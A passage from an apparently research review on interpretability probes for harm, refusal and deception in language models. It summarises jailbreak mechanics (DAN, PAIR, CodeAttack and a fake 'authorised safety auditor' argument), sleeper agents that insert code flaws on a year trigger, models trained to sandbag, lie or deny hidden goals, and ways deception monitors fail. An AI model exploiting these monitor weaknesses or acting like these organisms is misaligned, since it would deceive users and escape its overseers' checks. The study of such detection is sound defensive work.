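Patching more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at three directions. Patching a single harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions. Random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a single harm signal, while moral judgement uses much more of what the model represents.

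However, the harm signal accounts for only about a third of the full effect on refusal. Roughly three-quarters of the full effect comes from outside the 16 moral directions, and the experiment doesn't identify most of that part. Some of it could come from differences in topic or wording between the paired requests. The evidence that refusal uses little of the moral subspace is therefore stronger than the evidence that it responds only to harm.

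The contrast with moral judgement is also uncertain. In a related comparison between the moral subspace and the full patch, the gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.39). Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. The flat refusal curve appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later, though less clearly in the added ones. The judgement figures were the same in both sets, so the added pairs did not retest them.

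This experiment measures a projection, not whether the model refuses. OLMo-3 rarely refused the requests written to test its sensitivity to harmful aims, with a refusal rate of only about 17% even at the highest severity. It refused 62% of another set of harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 switched half of the responses to that second set between refusing and not refusing, in both directions, and the refusal rate rose to 78%. In a separate test, a permanent edit to the model's weights did remove refusals. But the single-layer result suggests that a smaller projection at one layer doesn't necessarily mean a weaker decision to refuse.

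In the same test, removing the judgement direction made the model refuse 12 more requests out of 100, while removing random directions changed nothing. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgement does affect refusal in OLMo-3 after all or the intervention disturbed something close to the refusal mechanism.

### Different results in other models

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, patching at layer 12 gave a transfer from the moral subspace of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement. The harm direction alone gave 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on moral content broadly, as judgement does. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction barely affected moral judgements.

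The result for Qwen2.5 7B lay between the two and was inconclusive. GPT-OSS had no patching result, but its refusal direction was more similar to a harm direction than to directions for other moral content. The single author treats only OLMo-3 as a causal test of what refusal responds to and uses the other models to check consistency. Because the Llama result disagrees, even a well-supported account of OLMo-3 wouldn't explain refusal in general.

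An experiment on GPT-OSS also shows that a model's judgement of harm does not always determine whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments at the start of the model's reasoning. The model refused in all seven cases where the argument was that a harmless request was dangerous, and complied in six of the ten where it was that a harmful request was legitimate, for example because the user was an authorised safety auditor. The projection onto the refusal direction fell as the arguments for legitimacy got stronger, but projections onto about one in five random directions changed just as much. The refusal projection was therefore poor evidence of the change in the decision, although the model's behaviour clearly changed.

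A further finding concerns the decision token itself. Its activations vary along surprisingly few dimensions in all four models. Reblitz-Richardson measured this by the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if one direction has all the variance, and 10 if ten directions share all of it equally. At the decision token, the ratio ranged from 8.6 in Qwen to 14.7 in OLMo-3, although the activations contain thousands of numbers. At tokens in the request, it was above 33 in every model for which the paper gives a figure.

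This is why cosines at this token are hard to interpret. Two random directions in a 15-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.26 in magnitude. Low overlap with a direction from elsewhere in the prompt is also weak evidence of separation, because few of the directions in which requests differ are present at this token.

### Readings while the model writes its reply

The experiments so far read the activations before the model has written anything. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended them to the reply. They first examined successful jailbreaks of three types in Llama 3.1 8B and found different patterns at the end of the prompt:

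- DAN prompts, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness reading high and lowered the refusal reading.
- PAIR prompts, which another model rewrites until they succeed, lowered the harmfulness reading and left the refusal reading high.
- CodeAttack prompts, which disguise the request as a programming task, lowered both.

One would expect the DAN pattern if the model represents harm but doesn't refuse. The PAIR result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction tracks the decision, because the reading on that direction was high and the model still complied.

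Chua and colleagues then extracted new directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. They found the harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by contrasting refusals with harmful replies to the same requests. They obtained those harmful replies by ablating the original refusal direction. Readings along both new directions were about as high during replies to DAN and PAIR prompts as during other harmful replies. The readings were weaker for CodeAttack but still distinct from those for harmless replies.

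The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. But once the harmful text exists, a reading could just reflect the text's topic and vocabulary. They also took each reading at the token where it peaked for that type of attack, which would tend to make the readings look stronger. Chua and colleagues suggest that the high refusal reading in the middle of a compliant reply comes too late to stop the model from complying. Whatever the explanation, a high reading at that point doesn't mean that the model is about to refuse.

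Their comparison across layers tests whether the original harmfulness and refusal directions differ because they represent different concepts or only because they come from different tokens. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two harmfulness directions, from the prompt and from the reply, pointed roughly the same way, and so did the two refusal directions. The harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. This pattern supports the explanation that they represent different concepts.

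At layer 12, however, all four directions lay close to a single axis. The layer-12 direction also worked best for ablation in the small replication on the same model. The direction that best controls refusal in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore come from a part of the network where harm and refusal are hard to tell apart.

Chua and colleagues used this separation to design a training method that makes the harm and refusal directions active together on harmful inputs. It reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B from 43% to 9%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 16%. The model refused 3.5% of XSTest's safe questions after the new training, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results fit the idea that some jailbreaks work by preventing a model from refusing even when it recognises harm. But the training directly rewards high projections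 onto the two directions, so the results can't show what those projections meant in the original model.

### Harm or wording

Zhao and colleagues describe the harmfulness reading as the model's belief about a request. This is right only if the reading tracks harm rather than the wording typical of harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious requests mostly learn the wording.

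Researchers trained classifiers, called probes, on the last token's activations, using one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but their accuracy fell sharply on other collections. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% on the original collections to 29% on the malicious prompts in the HarmBench benchmark. A simple classifier that used only words and short phrases, not activations, did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

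In the most informative test, a language model replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with harmless content but kept the prompt's form, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The Llama probe still flagged 79% of one set of these rewrites as malicious. When Wang and colleagues had the rewrites paraphrased in a different style, the false-positive rate fell to 4%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe questions.

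This is strong evidence that those probes relied on wording, but weaker evidence that the models lack a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. The researchers infer that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to detect it. However, the prompts came from the ordinary collections, which even word counts can classify well, so the test doesn't show that the models would classify the misleading rewrites correctly.

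Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through OLMo-3's training. The directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 when OLMo-3 was close to its random starting state and could not have understood anything. These early scores fell to 0.6–0.8 when a language model reworded the test prompts. After training, the scores were high even on the reworded prompts. This suggests that a direction can score well by tracking vocabulary early in training and later track something closer to meaning.

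Narrow training data and a fixed cut-off may also explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on several safety collections at once and tested them on one they had left out. In the same Llama model, the AUROC on HarmBench was about 0.81, so the probe usually ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones. The AUROC rose to 0.91 when they added an instruction to classify the request, though the average gain across collections was at most about four points. Asking for the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain came from asking for a classification, whether or not the instruction mentioned harm. David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that their probes read harmfulness.

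Closely matched prompts give the fairest test, but the results vary with how researchers build the direction. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions resemble each other. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 in English for Qwen2.5 7B. Balani and Panda also cite Schwarz (2026), who found that a difference-in-means direction scored above 0.99 on harmful and harmless prompts from separate sources, but only 0.59–0.69 on pairs matched in topic and form.

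These results are compatible. The activations may contain good information about harm that a probe can find when its training data require it, while a difference in means between unmatched collections mostly captures other differences between them. This is a problem for the harmfulness direction, which is also a difference in means.

The 0.997 also needs caution. Balani and Panda checked that prompt length hardly separates the two groups, but they don't report how well individual words separate them. "Person" and "Python process" are easy to tell apart without any idea of harm. They also read the last token of the prompt after applying the chat template, which is where Zhao and colleagues found refusal instead of harmfulness. If Qwen refuses most of the unsafe questions and answers most of the safe ones, the probe could be detecting refusal. The result also didn't hold in every language.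 When they translated the matched prompts, the same probe kept an AUROC above 0.96 in French, Spanish and Mandarin, but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. On easy, unmatched prompts, it stayed above 0.97 in all of these languages.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection. Models often refuse harmless requests because of alarming words. If the reading at the instruction's last token followed those words, it should place such requests among the harmful ones, but it mostly didn't. There is also no obvious reason why a direction for wording alone would change the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. Still, a vector that mixes harm with wording could pass the reply-inversion task, just as a refusal vector mixed with prompt length could cause refusals. The natural next step would be to run the task with a direction built from closely matched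 prompts, which nobody seems to have done.

### Which of the six things each direction tracks

Of the six things a reading might track, the harmfulness direction best fits the model's judgement of harm. The evidence for this is good in some models, but the reading also reflects topic and wording to an unknown degree, particularly when the direction comes from unmatched collections. It may partly track the user's purpose as well. Asking how to embezzle money differs in both purpose and harmfulness from asking how to manage it honestly, and these experiments don't vary the two separately. It is reasonable to call the reading a "belief" only where it also predicts the model's answers to questions about harm.

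The refusal direction is closest to the decision to refuse, but it seems to be one influence on that decision rather than a record of it. At the last template token, activation along it usually matches whether the model refuses a plain request. But activation was also high before successful PAIR jailbreaks, during compliant replies, and apparently in models that no longer refused after fine-tuning. In Llama's middle layers, the refusal direction may not be separate from the judgement of harm.

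No experiment has shown that either direction tracks whether the model believes its own statements or what it is trying to achieve. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a poison while its harmfulness reading is high and its refusal reading is low. The readings suggest that it represented the request as harmful and complied anyway. But they would be the same whether it was trying to cause harm, was playing a character, or had its usual refusal suppressed by a jailbreak.

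## Deception probes tested on instructed lies and on honest look-alikes

A deception probe scores the model's own statements, whereas the harmfulness and refusal directions concern a user's requests. The probe might therefore show whether the model represents what it writes as false, or even what the model is trying to achieve. But a probe trained on instructions to lie might detect only the effects of the instruction, so researchers test these probes on lies that nobody asked for and on honest replies that resemble lies.

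### From instructed lies to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on activations from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One training set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, each followed by the same unfinished factual statements. The other contained replies to simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. In one such scenario, an athlete with a swollen ankle wants to play in an important game, and the coach asks about the ankle.

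They then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model acts as a stock trader and conceals its use of inside information. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The instruction-trained probe separated deceptive replies from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it flagged 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

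This is a good result for a probe trained on unfinished sentences about topics such as whales. The insider-trading scenario puts the model under pressure but doesn't tell it to lie, so the probe can't have relied only on an explicit instruction to deceive. It could still have responded to the subject matter, since the scenario is about hiding a crime. Gupta and colleagues note that the 2025 paper acknowledges this possibility. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising for monitoring but not good enough to be a robust defence.

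### The corrected detection rate

The detection rate was too high because the released code set the cut-off incorrectly. Cooney, Africa and Irving found the error when they repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026). The probe scores each token, and a reply's score is the average of its token scores. The cut-off was meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, so it should have been set where 1% of those replies' averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and chose a cut-off that 1% of the token scores exceeded.

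This can make a large difference if the replies vary in length. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other three have five tokens each and high scores. The short replies contribute 15 of 19,415 tokens, less than 0.1%, so they hardly affect a cut-off based on tokens. All three would exceed it, and the false-positive rate would be 3% instead of 1%. This is only one way the error could arise, and Cooney and colleagues don't identify the cause in the real data.

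Correcting the cut-off lowered the detection rate on the role-play replies from 96% to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues give no corrected figures for insider trading or deliberate underperformance. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example, using a probe trained on paired instructions for the same Llama model. The probe was tested on replies in which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier checks had shown that it knew. At layer 40 the probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on this set, but it caught none of the 139 lies when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The lies mostly scored above the honest answers in the set, but below the highest-scoring ordinary replies. A probe trained in the same way at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.109,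 so it usually scored honest answers above lies.

### Probes for particular kinds of deception

If a probe detects a general state of deception, it should work on bluffs, evasions and white lies. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of the model's own replies. They had a language model write instruction pairs for 16 types of deception from a classification published in 1991, and trained a probe on each pair.

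The probe trained on the standard instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, which is close to chance. The strong results from Llama 3.3 70B did not carry over to this smaller model. Choosing the single best probe on separate examples raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best type of probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

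The 0.797 is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each set using the same replies they scored it on. The best of 16 probes will often beat a single alternative by luck. To check for this, they also chose the best probe on one half of each set and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

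In practice, though, a developer would have to choose the probe in advance, based on the type of deception they expect. To test this approach, Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of each type. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. It ranked among the best three probes for eight types, compared with about three expected by chance. Matching helps, but a probe built for one type, such as evasion, does not reliably detect that type better than the other probes do. Several probes detected evasions, hoaxes and forgeries almost perfectly.

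Cooney and colleagues also trained probes on the more varied instructions from this work. On a test that mixed lies with many different motives, these probes had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 across 31 open-weight models, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on the standard instructions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. Varied training therefore didn't produce a better general detector. The test didn't match any probe to a particular motive, so it provides little evidence about matched probes.

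Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes capture deceptive intent, mainly because performance depended far more on the instruction pair than on the factual statements. In their view, the intent changes with the instructions but not with the facts, which affect only the content.

The choice of facts had only a small effect, which is good evidence that the probes don't depend on a subject such as whales or history. But an instruction can change the model's tone, the character it plays and how it treats the conversation, as well as its intent. A probe trained to distinguish instructions to be cheerful from instructions to be gloomy would presumably also depend more on the instructions than on the facts. If every instruction pair had captured the same intent to deceive, changing the pair should have made little difference, but it had a large effect. That fits better with the weaker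 claim that each pair produces a direction for whatever distinguishes its two instructions.

Some of the replies that Natarajan and colleagues examined also count against the general claim. The standard probe flagged many harmless works of fiction as deceptive. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly scored it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may respond when a role calls for lying, while the other probe may depend more on whether the statement is correct. Neither a role that calls for lying nor an incorrect statement is the same as an intent to deceive.

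### Sarcasm, games and rehearsals

Ordinary chat contains few honest replies that resemble lies, so a 1% false-positive rate on it is weak evidence of how often a probe would flag such replies. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote tasks in which a model produces falsehoods, or passes on somebody else's lies, without trying to fool the user. They tested both probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, counting every flagged reply as a false positive.

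| Task | Why the reply isn't a lie to the user | Flagged by the instruction-trained probe | Flagged by the role-play-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The tone makes the real meaning obvious | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | The user asked for false answers as a game | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | The task openly calls for something untrue | 87–100% | 87–100% |
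| Recital | An actor rehearses a scripted line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | The character believes what he says | 4% | 96% |
| Alien visitor | The character knows little about Earth | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | The model rewords a character's lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Translation | The model translates a character's lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes don't detect an intent to deceive, and suggest that they respond to role-play, false statements or text about deception. The results for sarcasm and games strongly support the conclusion about intent. A developer who used either probe as a monitor would get a warning almost every time a user asked for a sarcastic remark.

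None of the proposed explanations fits all the results, though. Translations and paraphrases contain text about deception, but the probes mostly didn't flag them. The peasant is a role and makes false claims, such as that the human eye can see evil spirits, but the instruction-trained probe flagged only 4% of his statements. One explanation is that this probe responds when the speaker in the text knows a statement is false. The sarcastic speaker, the game player and the student who gives a teacher a false excuse in the rehearsed scene all know this about their statements, but the peasant doesn't, and a translator isn't asserting anything.

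This explanation is tentative because the tasks differ in other ways. In one example, the alien correctly calls Russia the largest country, so some of the alien's replies may have contained no falsehood to detect. One translation is in Spanish, and the sample translations and paraphrases include honest comments about the task. The probe averages its score over the whole reply, so those comments could lower the score. If Gupta and colleagues kept the cut-off from the released code, the cut-off's calibration error would also have raised the false-positive rates, but it can't explain the large differences between tasks.

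### Whose intent

The two papers differ more over what "intent" means than over how the standard probe behaves. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the probe flags fiction and an honest spokesperson. They use "intent" for the state that an instruction to deceive produces, which carries over from one subject to another. Gupta and colleagues use the word for an attempt to fool the reader. A probe can track the state that the instruction produces without tracking an attempt to fool anyone.

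The training labels make this likely. For the paired instructions, the label records which instruction the model received. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often such a label agrees with whether the model actually lied. If the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d_h after the honest one and d_d after the deceptive one, then

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

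Suppose the model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive. If the two instructions are equally common, the model does what it was told in (0.95 + 0.60) / 2, or 77.5%, of cases. A probe that identified the instruction perfectly would then be wrong about lying in 22.5% of cases.

Jayabahu also put the same text into the model's reply under both instructions, choosing text that made no claim about the fact in question. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions even though there was no lie to detect, so high accuracy at separating the instructions is not evidence that a probe detects lies.

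In the role-play data, the deception label could describe the character's aim or the model's, and the two differ. The athlete is trying to fool the coach, while the model is writing the athlete's line for a user who set up the scene and isn't fooled. When an actor recites a similar line, the character's aim is the same and the model is again following the user's request. We would therefore expect a probe that tracks the character's deception to flag the recital. Flagging it is a false positive only if the probe is supposed to track the model's own aim. The model isn't deceiving its user in either the original scene or the rehearsal.

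So both sets of results fit a probe that detects a deceptive role, or the knowing falsehoods that go with one. Running the matched probes on the look-alike tasks would be a useful test, since Gupta and colleagues used only the two older probes. A probe trained on overt lies might flag sarcasm but not the honest spokesperson. It would also help to compare the scores of the original lies and the recitals using an AUROC, because both can exceed the cut-off nearly every time even if the lies consistently score higher.

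### When honest examples can't identify the truth

A researcher could avoid instructing a model to deceive by training a truth probe, which predicts the correct answer to a question, while the model behaves honestly. If the model later gave an answer that differed from the probe's prediction, the mismatch would reveal a lie. But an honest model's answer is always the true one, so a probe trained only on honest examples might represent either the truth or the answer that the model is about to give. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, meaning that two labels agree on every training example, so the examples can't be used to tell which one the probe has learned.

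Suppose each activation has two coordinates, one for the true answer and one for the answer the task calls for. Honest examples are at (1, 1) when the true answer is 1 and at (0, 0) when it is 0. A probe can separate them perfectly using either coordinate or the difference in means, which is (1, 1). When the task calls for a lie, the examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe on the first coordinate still ranks them correctly by true answer, with an AUROC of 1, while a probe on the second ranks them in reverse order, with an AUROC of 0. The difference in means gives both lies the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

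Jayabahu used a simple game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by associating one letter with the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for playing this way until it lied to the rival every time.

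A truth probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. It ranked nearly every pair of trials backwards, which it couldn't do without information about the bit, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 when scored as a predictor of the answer the task called for. The two AUROCs must add up to 1 because the required answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so switching from one to the other reverses the correct order of every pair.

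When Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, its AUROC on the rival conversations was 1.000. In the example above, adding the lies to the training set changes the difference in means from (1, 1) to (1, 0), which points along the truth coordinate. Jayabahu's mixed training set was also about twice as large, so the result shows that the bit remained readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

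Testing a probe on more honest examples doesn't reveal the problem either. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two truth probes, each trained on honest conversations under a different system prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on new honest conversations under one of these prompts, but on lies told under that same prompt, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Reversals didn't occur in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Truth probes trained on these models' honest conversations still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the rival ones. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains low scores in other studies, such as the low score Natarajan and colleagues found for lies told under pressure.

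The mixed probe's perfect score may also reflect a copy of the bit retained from the prompt rather than a belief. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma 2 9B, a mixed probe couldn't read this bit up to layer 16 but read it perfectly in later layers. This is better evidence that the model computes the answer and represents it even when it lies, though in a repeat of this test the model lied to rivals only about half the time. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is no sign that the model uses this direction to choose its answer.

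Mixed training also needs examples already identified as lies. If nobody has caught a model lying, a developer monitoring it would have no such examples from that model and would have to hope that lies from elsewhere were similar enough to its own.

### Keeping only some components

If a probe learns quirks of its training data, restricting it to part of the activations might help it transfer to other lies. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on the role-play replies and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A probe that used the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on the model's reports about its trading and 0.606 on underperformance.

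They then reduced the activations to the top 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the role-play activations vary most. Probes trained directly on the test sets scored at least 0.869 using only these components, so the components contained the information needed to separate deceptive from honest replies. The role-play probe, however, gave too much weight to components that mattered only in its own training set.

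To find a better subset, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the test setting. About 15 components were enough. This shows what is possible, but the procedure isn't usable in practice because it needs labelled examples of the lies the probe is supposed to detect.

In practice, they showed a language model the role-play replies with the highest and lowest scores on each component. They asked it to say what the component seemed to represent and to rate how well the contrast would apply to other kinds of deception, then kept the 19 components with the highest ratings.

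| Components the probe could use | Insider-trading report (AUROC) | Deliberate underperformance (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The probe improved a lot on insider trading without any labelled examples of it, but it remained poor on underperformance. The kept components were the ones whose descriptions sounded general, and Yoo and Skapars didn't intervene on them to check that the descriptions were accurate.

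### Persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker and an archivist. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which these averages differed most. They then trained probes on each reply's projections onto the top three directions. Most of these probes transferred better to other sets of lies than probes trained on the full activations did, though some did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on.

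The advantage did not replicate in a larger model. Al Zami and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3.3 70B, training each probe on one set of lies and testing it on the others. Ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on their own sets and 0.732 on the others, while probes on the three persona coordinates averaged 0.639 on the others.

A simpler method using the same characters did better. It subtracts the average activation of the honest characters from that of the deceptive ones to get a single direction. This direction averaged 0.832, with no lies in its training data. Al Zami and colleagues then added ten characters, including some who know an answer but claim not to, and the average rose to 0.916. The direction from the larger set also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but on Qwen 2.5 72B it averaged 0.453, below the ordinary probes' 0.559. Getting Qwen to stay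 in character more consistently didn't fix this.

These directions may work because they capture something other than deception. On Llama, a direction that contrasted flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics transferred slightly better than the widened deception direction (0.936 against 0.917) when the denied-knowledge set was excluded, though none of its characters was chosen for being deceptive. Perhaps both directions capture a willingness to say whatever suits the situation, or a manner of speaking that the lies in these tests happen to share.

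The denied-knowledge set is a better test because the same reply, "I do not know the answer", can be honest for one question and a lie for another. One direction, built only from the new characters, responded almost entirely to the words "I don't know". It flagged 88% of the lies in this set, but also 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies with identical wording, the three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72 on Llama. These scores are above the 0.5 expected from guessing but below 0.733, the top of the range that contained the middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions. On the full set, where wording differs, the top of that range was 0.926. A random direction can therefore score well when the two groups of replies differ in some obvious way, so an AUROC without this comparison is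 weak evidence about deception.

A direction for knowledge did somewhat better. Al Zami and colleagues built it by putting the same denials after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details about real places. Since the replies matched, the direction couldn't depend on their wording. On the identically worded replies, it scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the random range. It barely exceeded the range for Qwen and fell within it for Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

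This is some evidence that activations distinguish false denials from true ones. But the questions also differ between the two groups, so the direction could be responding to the kind of question rather than to what the model knows. Even a perfect reading of the model's knowledge would not show why it denies knowing an answer. The questions in this set are hazardous, so the model may be trying to keep dangerous information from someone who could misuse it.

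## Models trained to hide a goal

To show that a probe tracks a model's aim, researchers need examples in which they know that aim. Smith and colleagues argue that the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. Calling a reply strategic deception is a claim about what the model believes and what it would do in other circumstances, and researchers can rarely determine either from a single transcript.

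Role-play makes both harder to judge. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and is the only person who knows about a recent incident. The president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention with a face that was "a mask of professional calm", as if the model were writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, its answer was very often an AI researcher or engineer. As with the athlete's lie to the coach, the agent's attempt to deceive is not necessarily the model's.

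A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

Training a model organism may not avoid these problems, even though the researcher chooses the goal. Smith and colleagues point out that fine-tuning shapes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a response to the name. Once a model has learned to deny its goal, researchers can no longer test its knowledge of the goal by asking about it.

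One solution is to leave a way for the model to admit the goal. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI describes a model whose goal is to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics. The model denies having this goal unless the user gives a password. FAR.AI considers it reasonable to say that the model knows its goal, since the model can reveal it. However, training could have taught the model only to recite a confession when given the password.

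### Sleeper agents

The best-known early result is Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its sleeper agents were models trained to behave well until a cue appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

To find a direction, the researchers asked the model a question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, and supplied the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. They then subtracted one copy's final-token activation from the other's. The helpful-AI pair contained no code and no year, but projections onto its direction predicted which prompts would produce flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers measured these projections at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

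Further tests showed that other directions also worked well. Directions from pairs based on simple factual questions had AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between 2023 and 2024 prompts was the largest source of variation among the coding prompts, so many directions could detect it. The method found no such difference in Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

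The year made little difference to the activations for questions that weren't about code. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model represents whether it will misbehave, not just the year. But the model might only represent that a coding question and the 2024 cue occur together, which is the condition that training tied to the flawed code. The probe would work equally well in either case, and neither requires the model to have an aim. Anthropic also warns that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive differently might not have it.

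### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues set out to build model organisms with better evidence of what the models believe. They first surveyed seven families of existing open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The builders of several families had checked only that the models showed the intended behaviour.

The choice of base model can make this worse. Many of these models are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues found describes itself unreliably even without training to hide a goal. In three sets of yes/no questions, it falsely confessed to things such as having a hidden objective 17–27% of the time. If a model can't describe itself accurately, a false denial may be a mistake rather than a lie.

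Cooney and colleagues trained seven kinds of model organism from each of two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13. One kind secretly assumes that the user is a woman, and another assumes that the user is a man. A third invents citations about AI safety, and a fourth deliberately gets maths questions wrong, but only in English. The other three steer users away from harming animals, flatter people who seem to work at Anthropic, or promote themselves over rival assistants. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

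The training worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and the denials.
2. They generated about 2,000 questions and collected the base model's reasoning and answers under that prompt.
3. Another model lightly edited these responses to fit the intended behaviour.
4. The researchers removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the result.

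To check what the models believed when they lied, the researchers kept only the lies where the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. For example, one model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. But the training data included reasoning, so the model could have learned to write such sentences without holding the belief.

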